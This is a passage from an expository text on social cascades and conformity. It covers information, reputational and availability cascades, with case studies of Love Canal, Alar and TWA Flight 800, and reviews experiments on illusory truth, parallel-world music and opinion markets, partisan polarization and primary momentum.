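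This makes the theory hard to refute, because after any revolution anyone can say the society must have been at a tipping point. Adding detail to the model doesn't necessarily help. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, accepts that people probably care more about what their friends do than about what strangers in a distant city do, but warns that a model built on social networks assumes that networks matter, so it cannot show that they do.

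East Germany's history suggests that societies are seldom so close to revolution that a small shock can start one. The regime survived for 36 years after the 1953 revolt, through what must have been many small shocks. It fell after a large change, when it could no longer count on Soviet troops. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) also tries to explain why revolutionary cascades are rare, using computer simulations of Kuran's model to find what makes them more or less likely.

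Helbing compared protest rates across 2,226 country-years of authoritarian rule. The fitted rate ranged from about 1.5 protests a year per million people under the harshest regimes to 5.6 under the most open ones, but regime type alone accounted for only 5 percent of the variation. In Helbing's simulations, tighter control of information also makes the protests that do break out faster and larger. That prediction is still untested, because the country data measure only how often protests happen.

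The two kinds of conformity should also respond to different news. Evidence against a claim can break an information cascade, but it should do much less to a reputational one, whose members may already doubt the claim. Havel's greengrocer would not have taken down the sign after reading a critique of Marx. Someone in that position would respond to news that other people share their doubts, or that the punishment for saying so has become lighter.

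### Comparing anonymous and public answers

Asking people the same question in public and anonymously, as suggested earlier, helps show whether they are misstating their views or have learned from others. Watching how their public answers change after news also helps.

| | Information cascade | Reputational cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous answers | Same as public answers | Differ from public answers |
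| After good evidence against the claim | Public answers shift | Public answers mostly stay the same |
| After a poll showing that most people privately doubt it | Public answers shift, because the poll is evidence | Public answers shift, because dissent looks safer |

Kuran and Sunstein describe research that compares what people say to different audiences. Black Americans gave less liberal answers about police brutality when they believed their interviewer was white. White students who commented on other students' essays were gentler when they thought the writer was black, and this bias disappeared or even reversed in settings that ruled out communication between the races. Comparing two audiences is not enough to establish what someone believes, because the person may be insincere with both. For example, a graduate student might play down a toxic spill to sceptical advisers and exaggerate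 it to reporters.

People also have to believe that their answers are anonymous, which is hard under a dictatorship. One solution is a list experiment. Half the respondents see three harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same three plus a sensitive one. If the averages are 1.4 and 1.9, about half the respondents agree with the sensitive statement, yet nobody has revealed their own view. If 80 percent agree when asked openly, social pressure accounts for roughly 30 of those 80 points.

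When people give the same answers anonymously and in public, they are probably not falsifying their views, but this does not show that a cascade produced those views. People may each have good evidence, or they may sincerely believe what their party tells them.

The gap between what people say in public and what they say anonymously probably understates the influence of social pressure. Suppose 100 people all endorse a claim in public, but only 80 endorse it anonymously. The other 20 are misstating their views in public. But some of the 80 may believe the claim only because they heard all 100 endorse it and assumed everyone was sincere.

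## Availability cascades: how repetition turns a small risk into a public scare

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. Someone with several friends who have AIDS may overestimate how common the disease is, and someone who knows nobody with it may underestimate it. People also tend to overestimate deaths from accidents, which get heavy news coverage, and underestimate deaths from strokes and asthma.

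Kuran and Sunstein combined this shortcut with learning from others and fear of disapproval to explain public scares. An availability cascade usually begins with a striking event, such as a chemical leak. News reports make the harm easy to picture, so some people think the danger is serious and say so. Others hear them and agree, either because they find so much concern convincing or because they don't want to seem callous. The extra talk makes the harm even easier to picture, which alarms more people. Doubters go quiet, and people hear fewer reassuring facts.

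Small differences in how people respond can greatly change how far a scare spreads. Suppose each alarmed report leads to an average of r further reports. As long as r is below 1, 100 original reports produce 100 ÷ (1 − r) in total, which is 200 if r is 0.5 and 1,000 if r is 0.9. If r reaches 1, the reports keep coming until people lose interest or nobody is left to alarm. Kuran and Sunstein similarly argue that the same facts can lead to calm in one country and alarm in another. Their example is nuclear power, which was widely accepted in France and widely feared in the United States.

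They call a scare a cascade only if some people's alarm causes alarm in others, not if millions of people are separately frightened by the same broadcast.

Availability entrepreneurs, as Kuran and Sunstein call them, help many cascades along by publicising selected incidents to advance a cause. They may be activists, companies, politicians or officials. Businesses that want limits on damages awards publicise the case in which a jury awarded millions over a spilled cup of coffee. Suicide hotlines encourage stories about suicides at Christmas, a good time for fundraising, although the suicide rate is no higher then. These campaigners often believe what they say, partly because their friends believe it too.

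A local cascade affects only one area, social group or circle of activists. Kuran and Sunstein suggest that local cascades may explain why law students at Chicago seemed to hold different political opinions from those at Yale or Stanford. Liberal opinions met with disapproval at Chicago and approval at Yale and Stanford, so students heard them less often at Chicago. The students may also have chosen schools that suited them, and Kuran and Sunstein propose checking whether the differences last after graduation. A group that resists a national scare may be closer to the truth than everyone else.

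Availability campaigns can also do good. People who dislike second-hand smoke may say nothing because they fear seeming fussy, and a campaign can make it easier for them to object. Silence can be as harmful as a scare if it leads people to neglect a serious danger.

### Love Canal

Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company dumped about 21,000 tons of chemical waste in Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls. It covered the waste with soil and sold the site to the local school board for a dollar. The city built a school there, and a neighbourhood of more than 200 houses grew up around it. The canal overflowed in 1976 after years of heavy rain, and local newspapers began reporting burnt children, foul smells and black sludge.

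In June 1978 the stories alarmed Lois Gibbs, a housewife living nearby, who went door to door organising protests. That August the state health commissioner declared an emergency and proposed moving pregnant women and children under two. Other residents asked why the state considered them safe, and it agreed to move 239 families. In May 1980 the *New York Times* reported on its front page that a study had found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. No independent scientists had yet reviewed the study, and later reviewers rejected it. That same month, residents took two federal officials hostage, and President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families.

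By then many Americans believed that old waste dumps were poisoning the people who lived near them. In polls, 80 percent wanted the federal government to find and clean up such sites promptly. Congress responded in 1980 with the Superfund programme, which had cost $13.6 billion by 1994.

Kuran and Sunstein considered the alarm a costly mistake. They wrote that the contamination, "assuming it occurred", had never been proven to pose a significant risk to anyone. They cited a 1982 federal study that found no contamination in 6,000 samples of soil, air and water, and follow-up studies that found nothing unusual about the residents' health. Their source for the follow-up studies was a booklet on unfounded health scares by the American Council on Science and Health, a group that campaigns against such scares.

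The contamination at Love Canal was real. *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2008) reports that officials collected more than 800 air samples from 400 houses and found the highest levels of two chemicals in the homes nearest the landfill. The EPA's *Five-Year Review Report* (2008) describes a clean-up that included removing contamination from nearby properties, sewers and creeks. The early health studies were also less reassuring than Kuran and Sunstein suggested. The studies' results were mostly unclear or contradictory, and none of them followed residents beyond 1982 or looked at deaths.

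Gensburg and colleagues followed 6,181 former residents up to 1996 and compared their death rates with those in New York State outside New York City. *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents* (2009) made the same comparison for cancer in a slightly smaller group. In the table, a ratio of 1 means residents had the number of cases expected for their age and sex.

| Outcome | Ratio to expected number | 95 percent confidence interval |
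|---|---|---|
| Deaths from any cause | 1.04 | 0.96–1.12 |
| Deaths from heart attack | 1.39 | 1.16–1.66 |
| Deaths from injury or poisoning | 1.41 | 1.08–1.81 |
| All cancers | 0.95 | 0.83–1.05 |
| Bladder cancer | 1.44 | 0.91–2.16 |
| Kidney cancer | 1.48 | 0.76–2.58 |

Overall, the residents died and developed cancer at about the normal rates. The excess of heart attack deaths disappeared when the researchers compared the residents with the rest of Niagara County. Chance could explain the extra bladder and kidney cancers, although other research has linked both to similar chemicals. The cancer figures leave out everyone diagnosed before 1979.

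The evidence on babies is more worrying. *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents, Niagara Falls, New York* cites two early studies that both found an excess of low birth weight in "wet" homes, built where water might have carried the chemicals, but no overall excess compared with other areas. The Sun Journal (2004) reported preliminary state figures in which 3 percent of babies born to Love Canal families between 1983 and 1996 had birth defects, compared with 2 percent elsewhere upstate.

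These results have not settled the argument. The magazine article *Love Canal, Three Decades Later* concludes that residents were not especially prone to early death, cancer or birth defects, while Gibbs told Scott (2008) that the state's study was a "final whitewash". The fear of mass poisoning was exaggerated, but the evacuation is easier to defend than Kuran and Sunstein allowed. The health of people who left also can't show what would have happened if they had stayed.

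### Alar

Growers sprayed Alar on apples to keep them on the tree longer. About 1 percent of it was UDMH, a chemical suspected of causing cancer. In January 1989 Alar's manufacturer, Uniroyal, was halfway through a two-year safety study. Rats and mice given moderate amounts of Alar had developed no extra tumours, but those given large amounts of UDMH had.

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, calculated from these results that between 4,700 and 6,200 preschool children would develop cancer. The television programme *60 Minutes* presented the claim in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones. The Council planned "to create so many repetitions" of its message that ordinary shoppers couldn't avoid it. Shops and schools removed apples, and one caller to a helpline asked whether to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump. Washington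 State's apple industry lost at least $125 million in six months. Uniroyal stopped selling Alar in the United States before the end of the year.

The campaigners had put the risk at one in 4,200 exposed children, or about 238 per million. The Environmental Protection Agency first estimated 9 per million and later reduced this to 4. A United Nations panel concluded that Alar was not dangerous to people, although two public health scientists still defended the original warning in 1998. The public alarm was therefore out of proportion to the risk, but it had some basis. Even Kuran and Sunstein call the agency's final figure "doubtless a nontrivial risk".

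### TWA Flight 800

On 17 July 1996 a Boeing 747 flying from New York to Paris exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people on board. Many people suspected a bomb or a missile. President Clinton set up a commission on aviation security. After only 45 days it proposed extensive measures against terrorism, and Clinton signed most of them into law within a month. Kuran and Sunstein cite estimates that put the measures' direct cost to taxpayers at $400 million a year, and the total, including costs to passengers and businesses, at more than $6 billion.

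When Kuran and Sunstein wrote, investigators had recovered about 95 percent of the wreckage and found no sign that a bomb or missile was responsible, but they did not yet know the cause. In 2000 the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that fuel vapour in the centre wing tank had exploded, most likely because of an electrical fault. The public had been right that something was dangerous, but had mistaken a fuel tank hazard for terrorism. Regulators later required airlines to reduce the risk of fuel tank explosions, which the security measures had not addressed.

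Kuran and Sunstein argue that those measures might even cause more deaths, by making flying more expensive and encouraging people to drive, which is more dangerous. The hijackings of September 2001 showed that the terrorist threat to aviation was real, although they are not evidence about what destroyed Flight 800.

### Did people set aside their own evidence?

Kuran and Sunstein say that vast numbers of people were reacting to one another in all three cases, but much of what happened has simpler explanations. Millions of parents heard about Alar directly from television. A parent who hears that apples could give a child cancer can easily buy oranges instead, without knowing what the neighbours think. Almost none of these parents had any evidence of their own about Alar to set aside in favour of other people's views.

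The residents of Love Canal had their own evidence, including smells, sludge and illness in the family. People had complained about odours since the late 1950s. When officials tried to reassure them, many residents trusted what they had seen for themselves, which is almost the opposite of an information cascade. At their meetings, they could also compare evidence, such as the air readings from their homes.

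But they did not collect that evidence in a balanced way. Gibbs urged residents to report every possible symptom, even a few extra pimples. A list of symptoms can make a neighbourhood seem very unhealthy if nobody makes a similar list for another one. This could mislead people even if they all reported their own experience honestly and never deferred to anyone else.

Kuran and Sunstein describe an imaginary resident who first thinks the press is overreacting, then hears fewer and fewer people agree with her, and finally gives up her doubts. They don't identify a real resident who changed her mind this way.

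Officials are more likely to have followed the crowd. New York's governor, Hugh Carey, was seeking re-election when angry residents accused him of killing their children. But he toned down his statements after scientists questioned the danger, so he was paying some attention to the evidence. Other officials may have been sincerely worried. In April 1980, *Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes in the Love Canal Area*, by Vianna, Polan and colleagues at the state health department, suggested that miscarriages and low birth weight might be early signs of chemical poisoning. There may also have been pressure not to report harm, since the activist newsletter Rachel's Hazardous Waste News accuses state authorities of attacking researchers who did.

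The evidence about Flight 800 is weaker. Kuran and Sunstein say there were "indications" that officials privately doubted the terrorism theory, but don't describe them. Some of the public suspicion came from direct observation, because more than 250 witnesses had reported a streak of light in the sky. Investigators concluded that most of them had probably seen the burning plane.

Researchers could have run a better test at Love Canal by asking residents how worried they were and comparing the answers with the air readings from their basements. If residents were following one another, those who became worried late should have been about equally worried whatever their readings. If they were responding to the hazard, people with higher readings should have been more worried.

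The alarm's persistence also fits poorly with a purely informational cascade. In 1980 a panel of experts appointed by Carey endorsed none of the reports of serious illness, but this made little difference to the public, perhaps because people who suspect a cover-up have little reason to trust a government panel. Kuran and Sunstein say that a cascade based on little information can collapse after a small shock, but also that the resulting belief can survive after scientists discredit it. Since the theory allows for both outcomes, neither is much evidence for it.

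### What failed scares could show

Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that they chose these cases because they "nicely illustrate" the theory. They add that their argument doesn't depend on the choice, and that readers who disagree about one case could substitute another. Examples chosen this way are suitable for explaining how an availability cascade might work, but they cannot show how often cascades happen or what causes them.

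Suppose activists campaign about 90 out of 100 possible hazards. Nine of those 90 lead to a public scare, as does one of the other ten, so the chance of a scare is 10 percent with or without a campaign. But someone who studied only the scares would find that nine of the ten followed a campaign, and might conclude that campaigns cause scares.

To test whether repetition amplifies public alarm, researchers would need to list hazards when the first reports appear, before knowing which will cause alarm. They could then compare hazards with similar scientific evidence and similar initial coverage. If repetition amplifies alarm, some of these hazards should cause very different levels of concern because of minor early events, such as a busy news day. If people are mainly responding to the hazard itself, the levels should usually be similar.

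Kuran and Sunstein mention several scares that never spread. Reports about the dangers of X-rays and driving changed behaviour very little, which they attribute to the obvious disadvantages of giving up either one. In the 1980s many gay men continued to have unprotected sex despite constant news about AIDS. Heavy coverage is therefore not enough to change what people do. The theory would be easier to test if it predicted which dangers people will ignore. The difficulty of avoiding a danger is a good predictor to try first, since parents could give up apples much more easily than cars.

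### Repetition without a crowd

People tend to find a statement more believable if they have seen or heard it before, even when they have learned nothing new about it. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In an experiment that Kuran and Sunstein cite, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked students to rate the truth of 60 statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared every time, and their average rating rose from about 4.2 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale.

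Dechêne and colleagues combined 51 studies in *The Truth About the Truth* (2010). Repeating statements raised their truth ratings by 0.39 standard deviations over their first ratings, and repeated statements scored 0.49 standard deviations higher than new ones. If ratings follow a bell curve, repetition would make an average statement more believable than 65 to 69 percent of new statements.

Later experiments suggest limits to the effect. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, found average ratings of 4.52 for repeated statements and 4.14 for new ones, again on a seven-point scale. The difference shrank as the gap between exposures increased from a few minutes to a month. Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people some statements up to 27 times. Belief kept rising, but the second exposure raised it most and later ones added less and less.

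*Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (Fazio et al., 2015) found that repetition raised participants' belief even in false statements they knew enough to reject, such as the claim that a sari is a short pleated skirt worn by Scots. This resembles a cascade in that people give their own evidence too little weight, but it can happen to someone reading alone who has no idea what anyone else believes.

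Repetition can also make an opinion seem more popular than it is. In experiments by Weaver and colleagues (2007), people who heard one member of a group repeat an opinion thought more of the group shared it, even when they knew only one person had spoken. One persistent campaigner could therefore have some of the influence of many people.

An experimenter could separate the effect of repetition from that of learning from others by showing everyone a claim six times and varying whether one person or six people made it. If one speaker is as persuasive as six, repetition is enough to explain the result. If six independent speakers are more persuasive, people are also learning from others. Repetition alone seems too weak to explain Love Canal or Alar, since a half-point rise in belief on a seven-point scale would not make many people leave their homes. Repetition could still matter if it persuades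 a few more people to speak up, and they then influence others.

### Should experts decide which fears are justified?

To give governments time to check the facts during a scare, Kuran and Sunstein propose independent scientific review, cost-benefit analysis and a congressional committee to compare risks. A public website would publish the latest risk estimates and the results of anonymous opinion polls. They also cautiously support laws that let producers sue anyone who knowingly spreads falsehoods about their products, though they recognise that such laws might discourage honest warnings.

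One objection is that these proposals treat expert estimates as the correct measure of risk. The psychologist Paul Slovic has argued that ordinary people reasonably care about more than the number of deaths. They may object more to a risk if it falls on children, or if they had no choice about taking it.

Kuran and Sunstein accept that such preferences should influence policy, as long as people have the facts right. They say a government would not have to start with bicycles, even if regulating them would save more lives than regulating power plants. But this reply is less helpful when the facts are still uncertain. Scientific review might have kept the flawed chromosome study of Love Canal off the front page, but a pregnant woman living there in 1978 still would not have known whether it was safe to stay.

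## Whether early opinions decide later ones

If people adopt the views they hear, whoever speaks first should have a lasting effect on what everyone else believes. This is hard to check in ordinary life, because each public controversy happens only once and people who agree may have the same reasons rather than having copied each other.

Members of a group may behave alike because each of them responds to how common the behaviour is, or because they are similar people in similar circumstances. The economist Charles Manski calls the difficulty of telling these explanations apart the reflection problem. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, Manski (2006) compares it to watching a person and their image in a mirror. An observer can't tell from their movements alone whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or something else moves both. Watching more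 people in front of more mirrors would not help, because the observer needs to know how mirrors work.

Suppose the residents of several towns worry about local factories, and everyone in a town breathes equally dirty air. Let S be the share of residents who are worried and Z the level of pollution, from 0 to 1. A simple version of the model in Manski (1991), *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, is

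S = βS + γZ, which gives S = γZ ÷ (1 − β)

where β measures how strongly people respond to their neighbours' worry and γ how strongly they respond to the pollution. If β is 0.5 and γ is 0.3, then S = 0.6Z. If β is 0 and γ is 0.6, then S = 0.6Z again. No amount of data on pollution and worry can tell these two cases apart, although they have different consequences. A leaflet that directly lowers each person's worry by 10 points lowers it by 10 points overall if neighbours have no influence, but eventually by 20 if β is 0.5.

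Researchers also need to know whose views each person pays attention to, and they cannot learn this from data on behaviour. Manski thinks this is why many economists can regard social influence as mostly an illusion, and sociologists can treat it as fundamental, without either side having to change their view.

To test whether early opinions influence later ones, researchers can randomly divide participants into several groups, usually called worlds, and let each person see only what earlier people in their own world did. The worlds start out alike except for chance differences, so if they end up differing more than chance would explain, people must have influenced one another.

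### The Music Lab

The best-known experiment of this kind concerned pop music. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and let them listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were divided into eight groups, called worlds, and could also see how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song.

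In all eight worlds, popular songs took a larger share of the downloads than they did when people chose independently. Each song's popularity also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Songs that did best in the independent group rarely did badly in the eight worlds, and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish at almost any rank. Salganik and Watts (2009) found similar results with a different pool of participants.

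Both effects were larger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid. The ordered list makes this a less pure test of social influence, since people may try the top songs just because they are at the top.

Salganik and colleagues say their results resemble information cascades but are not identical to them. One difference is that participants could listen to a song before downloading it. Other people's choices may have had more influence on which songs participants tried than on what they thought of those songs.

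The worlds were also becoming more alike. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) reanalyzed the data by splitting each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and comparing each half with the ranking in the independent group. The table shows the average correlations across the eight worlds, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

| | Earlier half | Later half | Later half if nobody had influenced anyone |
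|---|---|---|---|
| Songs in a grid | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Songs listed by popularity | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

When the songs were shown in a grid, the effect of the early downloads had almost disappeared by the second half. It faded more slowly when the songs were ordered by popularity, and one of those eight worlds moved slightly away from the independent ranking.

A popular song can regain its lead after being falsely ranked last. For *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts reversed the download counts partway through, so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular and vice versa. The reversal reduced total downloads and weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity. But among the second half of participants, the original top song again led the one that had replaced it, by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other.

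### When a lead wears off

An early lead lasts only if it produces an equally large lead among the people who come next. Suppose that 40 percent of people would agree with a statement without hearing anyone else's opinion, but 90 percent of the first speakers agreed. If people give equal weight to their own inclination and to the share of earlier speakers who agreed, the next person has a 65 percent chance of agreeing. On average, this lowers the share who agree, so the pressure to agree gradually weakens.

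More generally, let q be the share who would agree without any influence, x the share who have agreed so far, and w the weight that people give to x:

chance that the next person agrees = (1 − w) × q + w × x

For any w below 1, this chance equals x only at x = q, so the lead keeps shrinking until x reaches q. If people respond in proportion to popularity, then, the population eventually returns to 40 percent, however strong the influence is.

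The population can correct itself so slowly, though, that it stays wrong for as long as anyone cares about the question. In this model the gap between x and q shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1 − w), where n is the number of people who have spoken. Halving the gap takes four times as many speakers if w is 0.5, and about a thousand times as many if w is 0.9.

Influence in experiments is usually much weaker than that. In Solomon Asch's conformity studies in the 1950s, people who heard everyone else in a group give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line repeated it 37 percent of the time. They did so only 9 percent of the time when one other person answered correctly. In another experiment that van de Rijt reviews, telling people that a petition had more than a million signatures instead of fewer than 100 raised the share willing to sign from 62 to 67 percent. In the urn game of Goeree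 and colleagues, majorities for the wrong guess were also smaller among later players than among earlier ones.

None of these experiments ran long enough to show where opinion would settle, so van de Rijt ran a larger one with 5,068 people online. It had seven questions with two options each, on subjects including wallpaper, music, imaginary election candidates and environmental measures. Between 31 and 41 percent of people chose the less popular option when they had no information about others' choices. The main group saw a running count of earlier choices, which began with about 120 invented votes for the less popular option and 8 for the other.

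The first hundred people chose the option falsely shown as popular about half the time. The formula above puts the weight they gave popularity at roughly 0.3. As real votes accumulated, the false lead shrank, and the other option won on all seven questions.

In a smaller group, each participant could choose only from the options that two randomly selected predecessors had chosen. If both had chosen the same one, the computer recorded that choice automatically. The less popular option then won on two of the seven questions, because fewer and fewer people could choose anything else. This is closer to the position of someone who only ever hears one side from friends, and who may adopt that side for lack of alternatives, even with no inclination to follow the crowd.

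"Self-correcting" is a slightly misleading term for the main group's behaviour, because Van de Rijt defines the better option as the one most people would choose independently. A population that corrects itself therefore returns to its original inclinations, whether or not they are right. If most people would find a false conspiracy theory plausible on first hearing it, this process would help the theory recover from a run of early sceptics.

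### Twenty political issues in ten worlds

In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) used parallel worlds to ask whether Democrats and Republicans could have ended up with each other's positions on an issue. They recruited 4,581 people in the United States, with equal numbers from each party, for two experiments.

Each experiment had ten worlds and the same 20 statements, on subjects such as robot lawyers, licences for jurors and whether life will be better in 100 years. The researchers had tested the statements beforehand to find ones on which people had few settled opinions. In two worlds, participants only said whether they agreed. In the other eight, they also learned which party had been more likely to agree so far in their world. The statement appeared in blue for the Democrats, red for the Republicans and purple if the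 parties were level.

The first experiment was a survey of 2,271 people. Without information about others, 51 percent of answers matched the view of most earlier participants from the same party, about what chance would produce. With that information, 62 percent matched. The average gap between the parties was also wider with the information, growing from 10 to 29 percentage points among people who identified strongly with their party and from 8 to 21 among the rest.

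Which party was more in favour of a statement often varied between worlds. In one world, most Democrats agreed with a statement about students' character and most Republicans disagreed, while the reverse was true in four others. Macy and colleagues report that on 13 of the 20 issues, the party more in favour in one world was less in favour in another, and that for a random issue and a random two of the eight worlds, the parties' positions differ between the two worlds 49 percent of the time.

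These figures must measure different things. At most 16 of the 28 pairs of worlds can disagree on an issue, which happens when the worlds split four against four, so 13 issues could account for at most 37 percent. Presumably the 13 are the issues with statistically significant reversals.

The worlds also produced different combinations of opinions, all within a single survey. In some worlds, people who agreed with a statement about foreign tax policy were more likely to agree with seven other statements, and in others they were less likely to. On average, the correlations between pairs of opinions in one world explained only 3 percent of the variation in those correlations in another. This is the most direct experimental evidence that part of an ideology could be accidental, rather than the result of a deeper principle that connects its opinions.

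### How much did the first ten people matter?

Macy and colleagues tested whether early responses or the issues themselves better predicted later party differences. The gap between the parties among the first ten people to respond to each statement in each world had a correlation of 0.67 with the gap among everyone who responded later. The gap in the worlds without influence, which measures an issue's own appeal to each party, was a weaker predictor.

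It is unclear how much weaker, because they give its correlation as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another. The square of 0.43 is about 0.18, so 0.18 is probably the share of variation explained, misreported as a correlation. If so, the correlations to compare are 0.67 and 0.43, and the first ten people still mattered more, but by less than the published contrast suggests.

The second experiment produced the opposite ranking. Its 2,310 participants each considered 15 of the statements and competed for 100 dollars by predicting which party would be more likely to agree with each one. A separate survey determined which predictions were correct. Participants first chose an explanation for their party's position, then made the prediction, and finally gave their own opinion.

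| | Survey | Prediction game |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,271 | 2,310 |
| Correlation of later party gaps with those among the first ten people | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Correlation of party gaps with those in the worlds without influence | 0.43 (also given as 0.18) | 0.69 |

The researchers had expected the prize to make people follow others more, but 38 percent of predictions in the influence worlds went against the lean that participants had just seen. Participants then tended to give opinions that matched their predictions. Having to explain a party's position probably made them think about the statement itself. If so, early opinions should matter more when people answer quickly, as many do in surveys and online, than when they have a reason to consider the content.

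The researchers in both experiments also deliberately chose issues with little appeal of their own, which gave that appeal less chance to shape opinions. The results are therefore a guide to new and obscure controversies. Macy and colleagues say that strong religious and ideological commitments shape opinions on subjects like abortion.

### Learning or loyalty?

The study does not show that anyone was in an information cascade in the strict sense, although its title refers to "opinion cascades". Participants had hardly any evidence about robot lawyers to set aside. More than a third of survey answers went against the participant's own party even when participants could see the party's position, so individual views still affected what people said.

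The colours also showed only which party was more in favour, not whether most people agreed, so someone who trusted both parties equally would learn almost nothing from them. For the colours to push the parties apart, people must have either trusted their own side's judgement more or wanted to take its side. The question encouraged taking sides by beginning "As a Democrat" or "As a Republican". Fear of disapproval is a less likely explanation, since participants never interacted.

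An experimenter could separate trust from loyalty by telling people how many answers the colour was based on. People who use the colour to judge the issue should give little weight to a lead based on three people and much more to one based on three hundred. The number should matter less to those who are showing which side they belong to.

Showing only a colour also helped early leads survive, which is why Macy and colleagues chose this format. In the Music Lab, each download of an unpopular song made it look slightly more popular to the next person, whereas a colour changes only when the other side takes the lead. Macy and colleagues found no sign that the worlds were converging between the first, middle and last thirds of participants.

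If participants learn only which answer is ahead, the statement that 40 percent of people would agree with on their own might get 55 percent agreement when "agree" is ahead and 25 percent when it is behind. An early lead for "agree" can now last indefinitely, with support settling at 55 percent. In another world, where "disagree" takes the early lead, support for the same statement can settle at 25 percent.

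Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024), in *The marginal majority effect*, worked out when this happens. Let M be the jump in the chance that someone chooses an answer as it moves from just behind to just ahead, which is 30 points in the example. If q is again the share who would choose it without influence, the chance just after it takes the lead is q + M/2. The lead can last if that is more than one half, or in other words if

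M > 1 − 2q

The right-hand side is the difference in appeal between the two answers, here 20 points. When people respond smoothly to popularity, there is no such jump, so a slightly less appealing answer can keep a lead only if the influence is very strong, and the result is then usually close to unanimity. With a jump, narrow majorities can last too. Lasting divisions of 55 to 45 are common in public opinion, and the simplest cascade model can't explain them because everyone in it ends up agreeing.

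The researchers then reanalysed three experiments, counting how often the answer that was less popular without influence finished ahead in at least one world. For the political statements, they counted how often the party less inclined to agree without influence ended up more in favour.

| Experiment | What participants saw | Reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Van de Rijt's seven choices | Number of earlier choices for each option | 0 of 7 |
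| Trivia and puzzles | Number of earlier choices for each option | 12 of 30 |
| Macy and colleagues' survey | Which party was more in favour | 19 of 20 |

Reversals occurred on 96 percent of the questions where the jump was larger than the difference in appeal, and on 17 percent of the others.

Counting a single reversal as enough is rather lenient. The political survey had eight influence worlds of about 220 people each. If the parties truly differed by five points on an issue and nobody influenced anyone, chance alone would reverse the gap in at least one world nearly nine times out of ten. The size of the gaps is better evidence. In the two worlds without influence, no issue divided the parties by more than chance could explain, but in one of the eight influence worlds, party majorities took opposite sides on six issues.

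Gelastopoulos and colleagues also found sizeable jumps in the trivia experiment, where participants could see the exact numbers. The jumps were largest for geometry questions, which need expertise, and smaller for visual puzzles that anyone can attempt. People may use a simple rule of following the majority when they don't know the answer. Most claims about secret plots are like the geometry questions in that few people can check them.

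Real political news is sometimes more like a colour and sometimes more like a count. Macy and colleagues argue that people usually know which party supports something but not by how much, which is true of established disputes. In a new dispute, people often learn their party's position from its leaders. The study mentions President Nixon, whose introduction of wage and price controls in 1971 led many ordinary Republicans to reverse their views. Politicians do not take positions at random, so real party positions need not be as accidental as the results of a survey that ten arbitrary strangers can tip.

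### Momentum in presidential primaries

American presidential primaries are a natural place to look for the influence of early opinions because states vote in turn and everyone can see the earlier results. In *A Theory of Momentum in Sequential Voting*, Ali and Kartik (2006) model an election in which some voters are unsure which of two candidates is better and each has a private signal. Momentum can arise in this model even though voters are rational, and it can depend on how well a candidate does compared with expectations.

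People learn something new only from results they didn't expect, as in Lohmann's account of the Leipzig marches. A candidate who wins 30 percent of the vote after predictions of 15 may therefore gain more support elsewhere than one who wins 40 percent as predicted.

Knight and Schiff (2010), in *Momentum and Social Learning in Presidential Primaries*, used daily polls from the 2004 Democratic contest to estimate how much early results influenced later voters. John Kerry's unexpected victories in early states shifted support elsewhere from Howard Dean to him. Early voters had up to five times as much influence on the outcome as late ones, which helps explain where candidates spent their advertising money.

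The order of the votes shows which way any influence ran, but other news may have arrived at the same time. After losing in Iowa, Dean gave a shouted speech that television stations replayed for days, and some voters may have reacted to that rather than to Kerry's victory. Winning early also brings a candidate coverage and money.

Even on these figures, late voters were not in a complete cascade, since a ratio of five to one suggests that their own views still had some effect on how they voted.

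People can also move to a winning candidate without thinking better of them. When several candidates appeal to the same voters, they split the vote, and a supporter of the weakest has good reason to switch to whichever is doing best. Deltas, Herrera and Polborn (2016) fitted a model with both vote splitting and learning about candidates' quality to the Democratic and Republican primaries of 2000 to 2012. Voting in sequence reduces vote splitting in the later states, but voters may unite behind a poor candidate. If people switch to avoid splitting the vote, some of what looks like a spreading belief in a candidate's merits is tactical voting. Pollsters can help to separate tactical switching from changes of opinion by asking people to rate the candidates as well as say whom they will vote for.

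### Do polls create their own majorities?

A bandwagon effect occurs when people support a party or candidate because others do. Opinion polls could cause one by showing voters who is ahead. Some research on primaries found that favourable polls improved people's ratings of a candidate, an effect that tactical voting can't explain.

*Jumping on the Bandwagon*, a study of the 2021 German federal election, shows how difficult a bandwagon effect is to detect during a real campaign. The researchers compared published polls with the voting intentions of people interviewed on successive days, and found no sign that voters' social class affected the relationship between the two. But although the published polls moved a good deal during the campaign, the intentions recorded in the interviews hardly changed, except for support for the Social Democrats, so the study could easily have missed a real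 effect. The two sets of figures also measured slightly different things, because the researchers counted people who did not plan to vote and the published polls left them out.

A rise in the polls followed by a rise in support would not have settled the matter either, because the same speech or scandal could have caused both, with the poll recording its effect first. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing recent poll results to a randomly chosen half of their respondents. If they also vary whether respondents see exact percentages or only who is ahead, they can find out whether the jump at the halfway mark affects opinions about real candidates as well as trivia.

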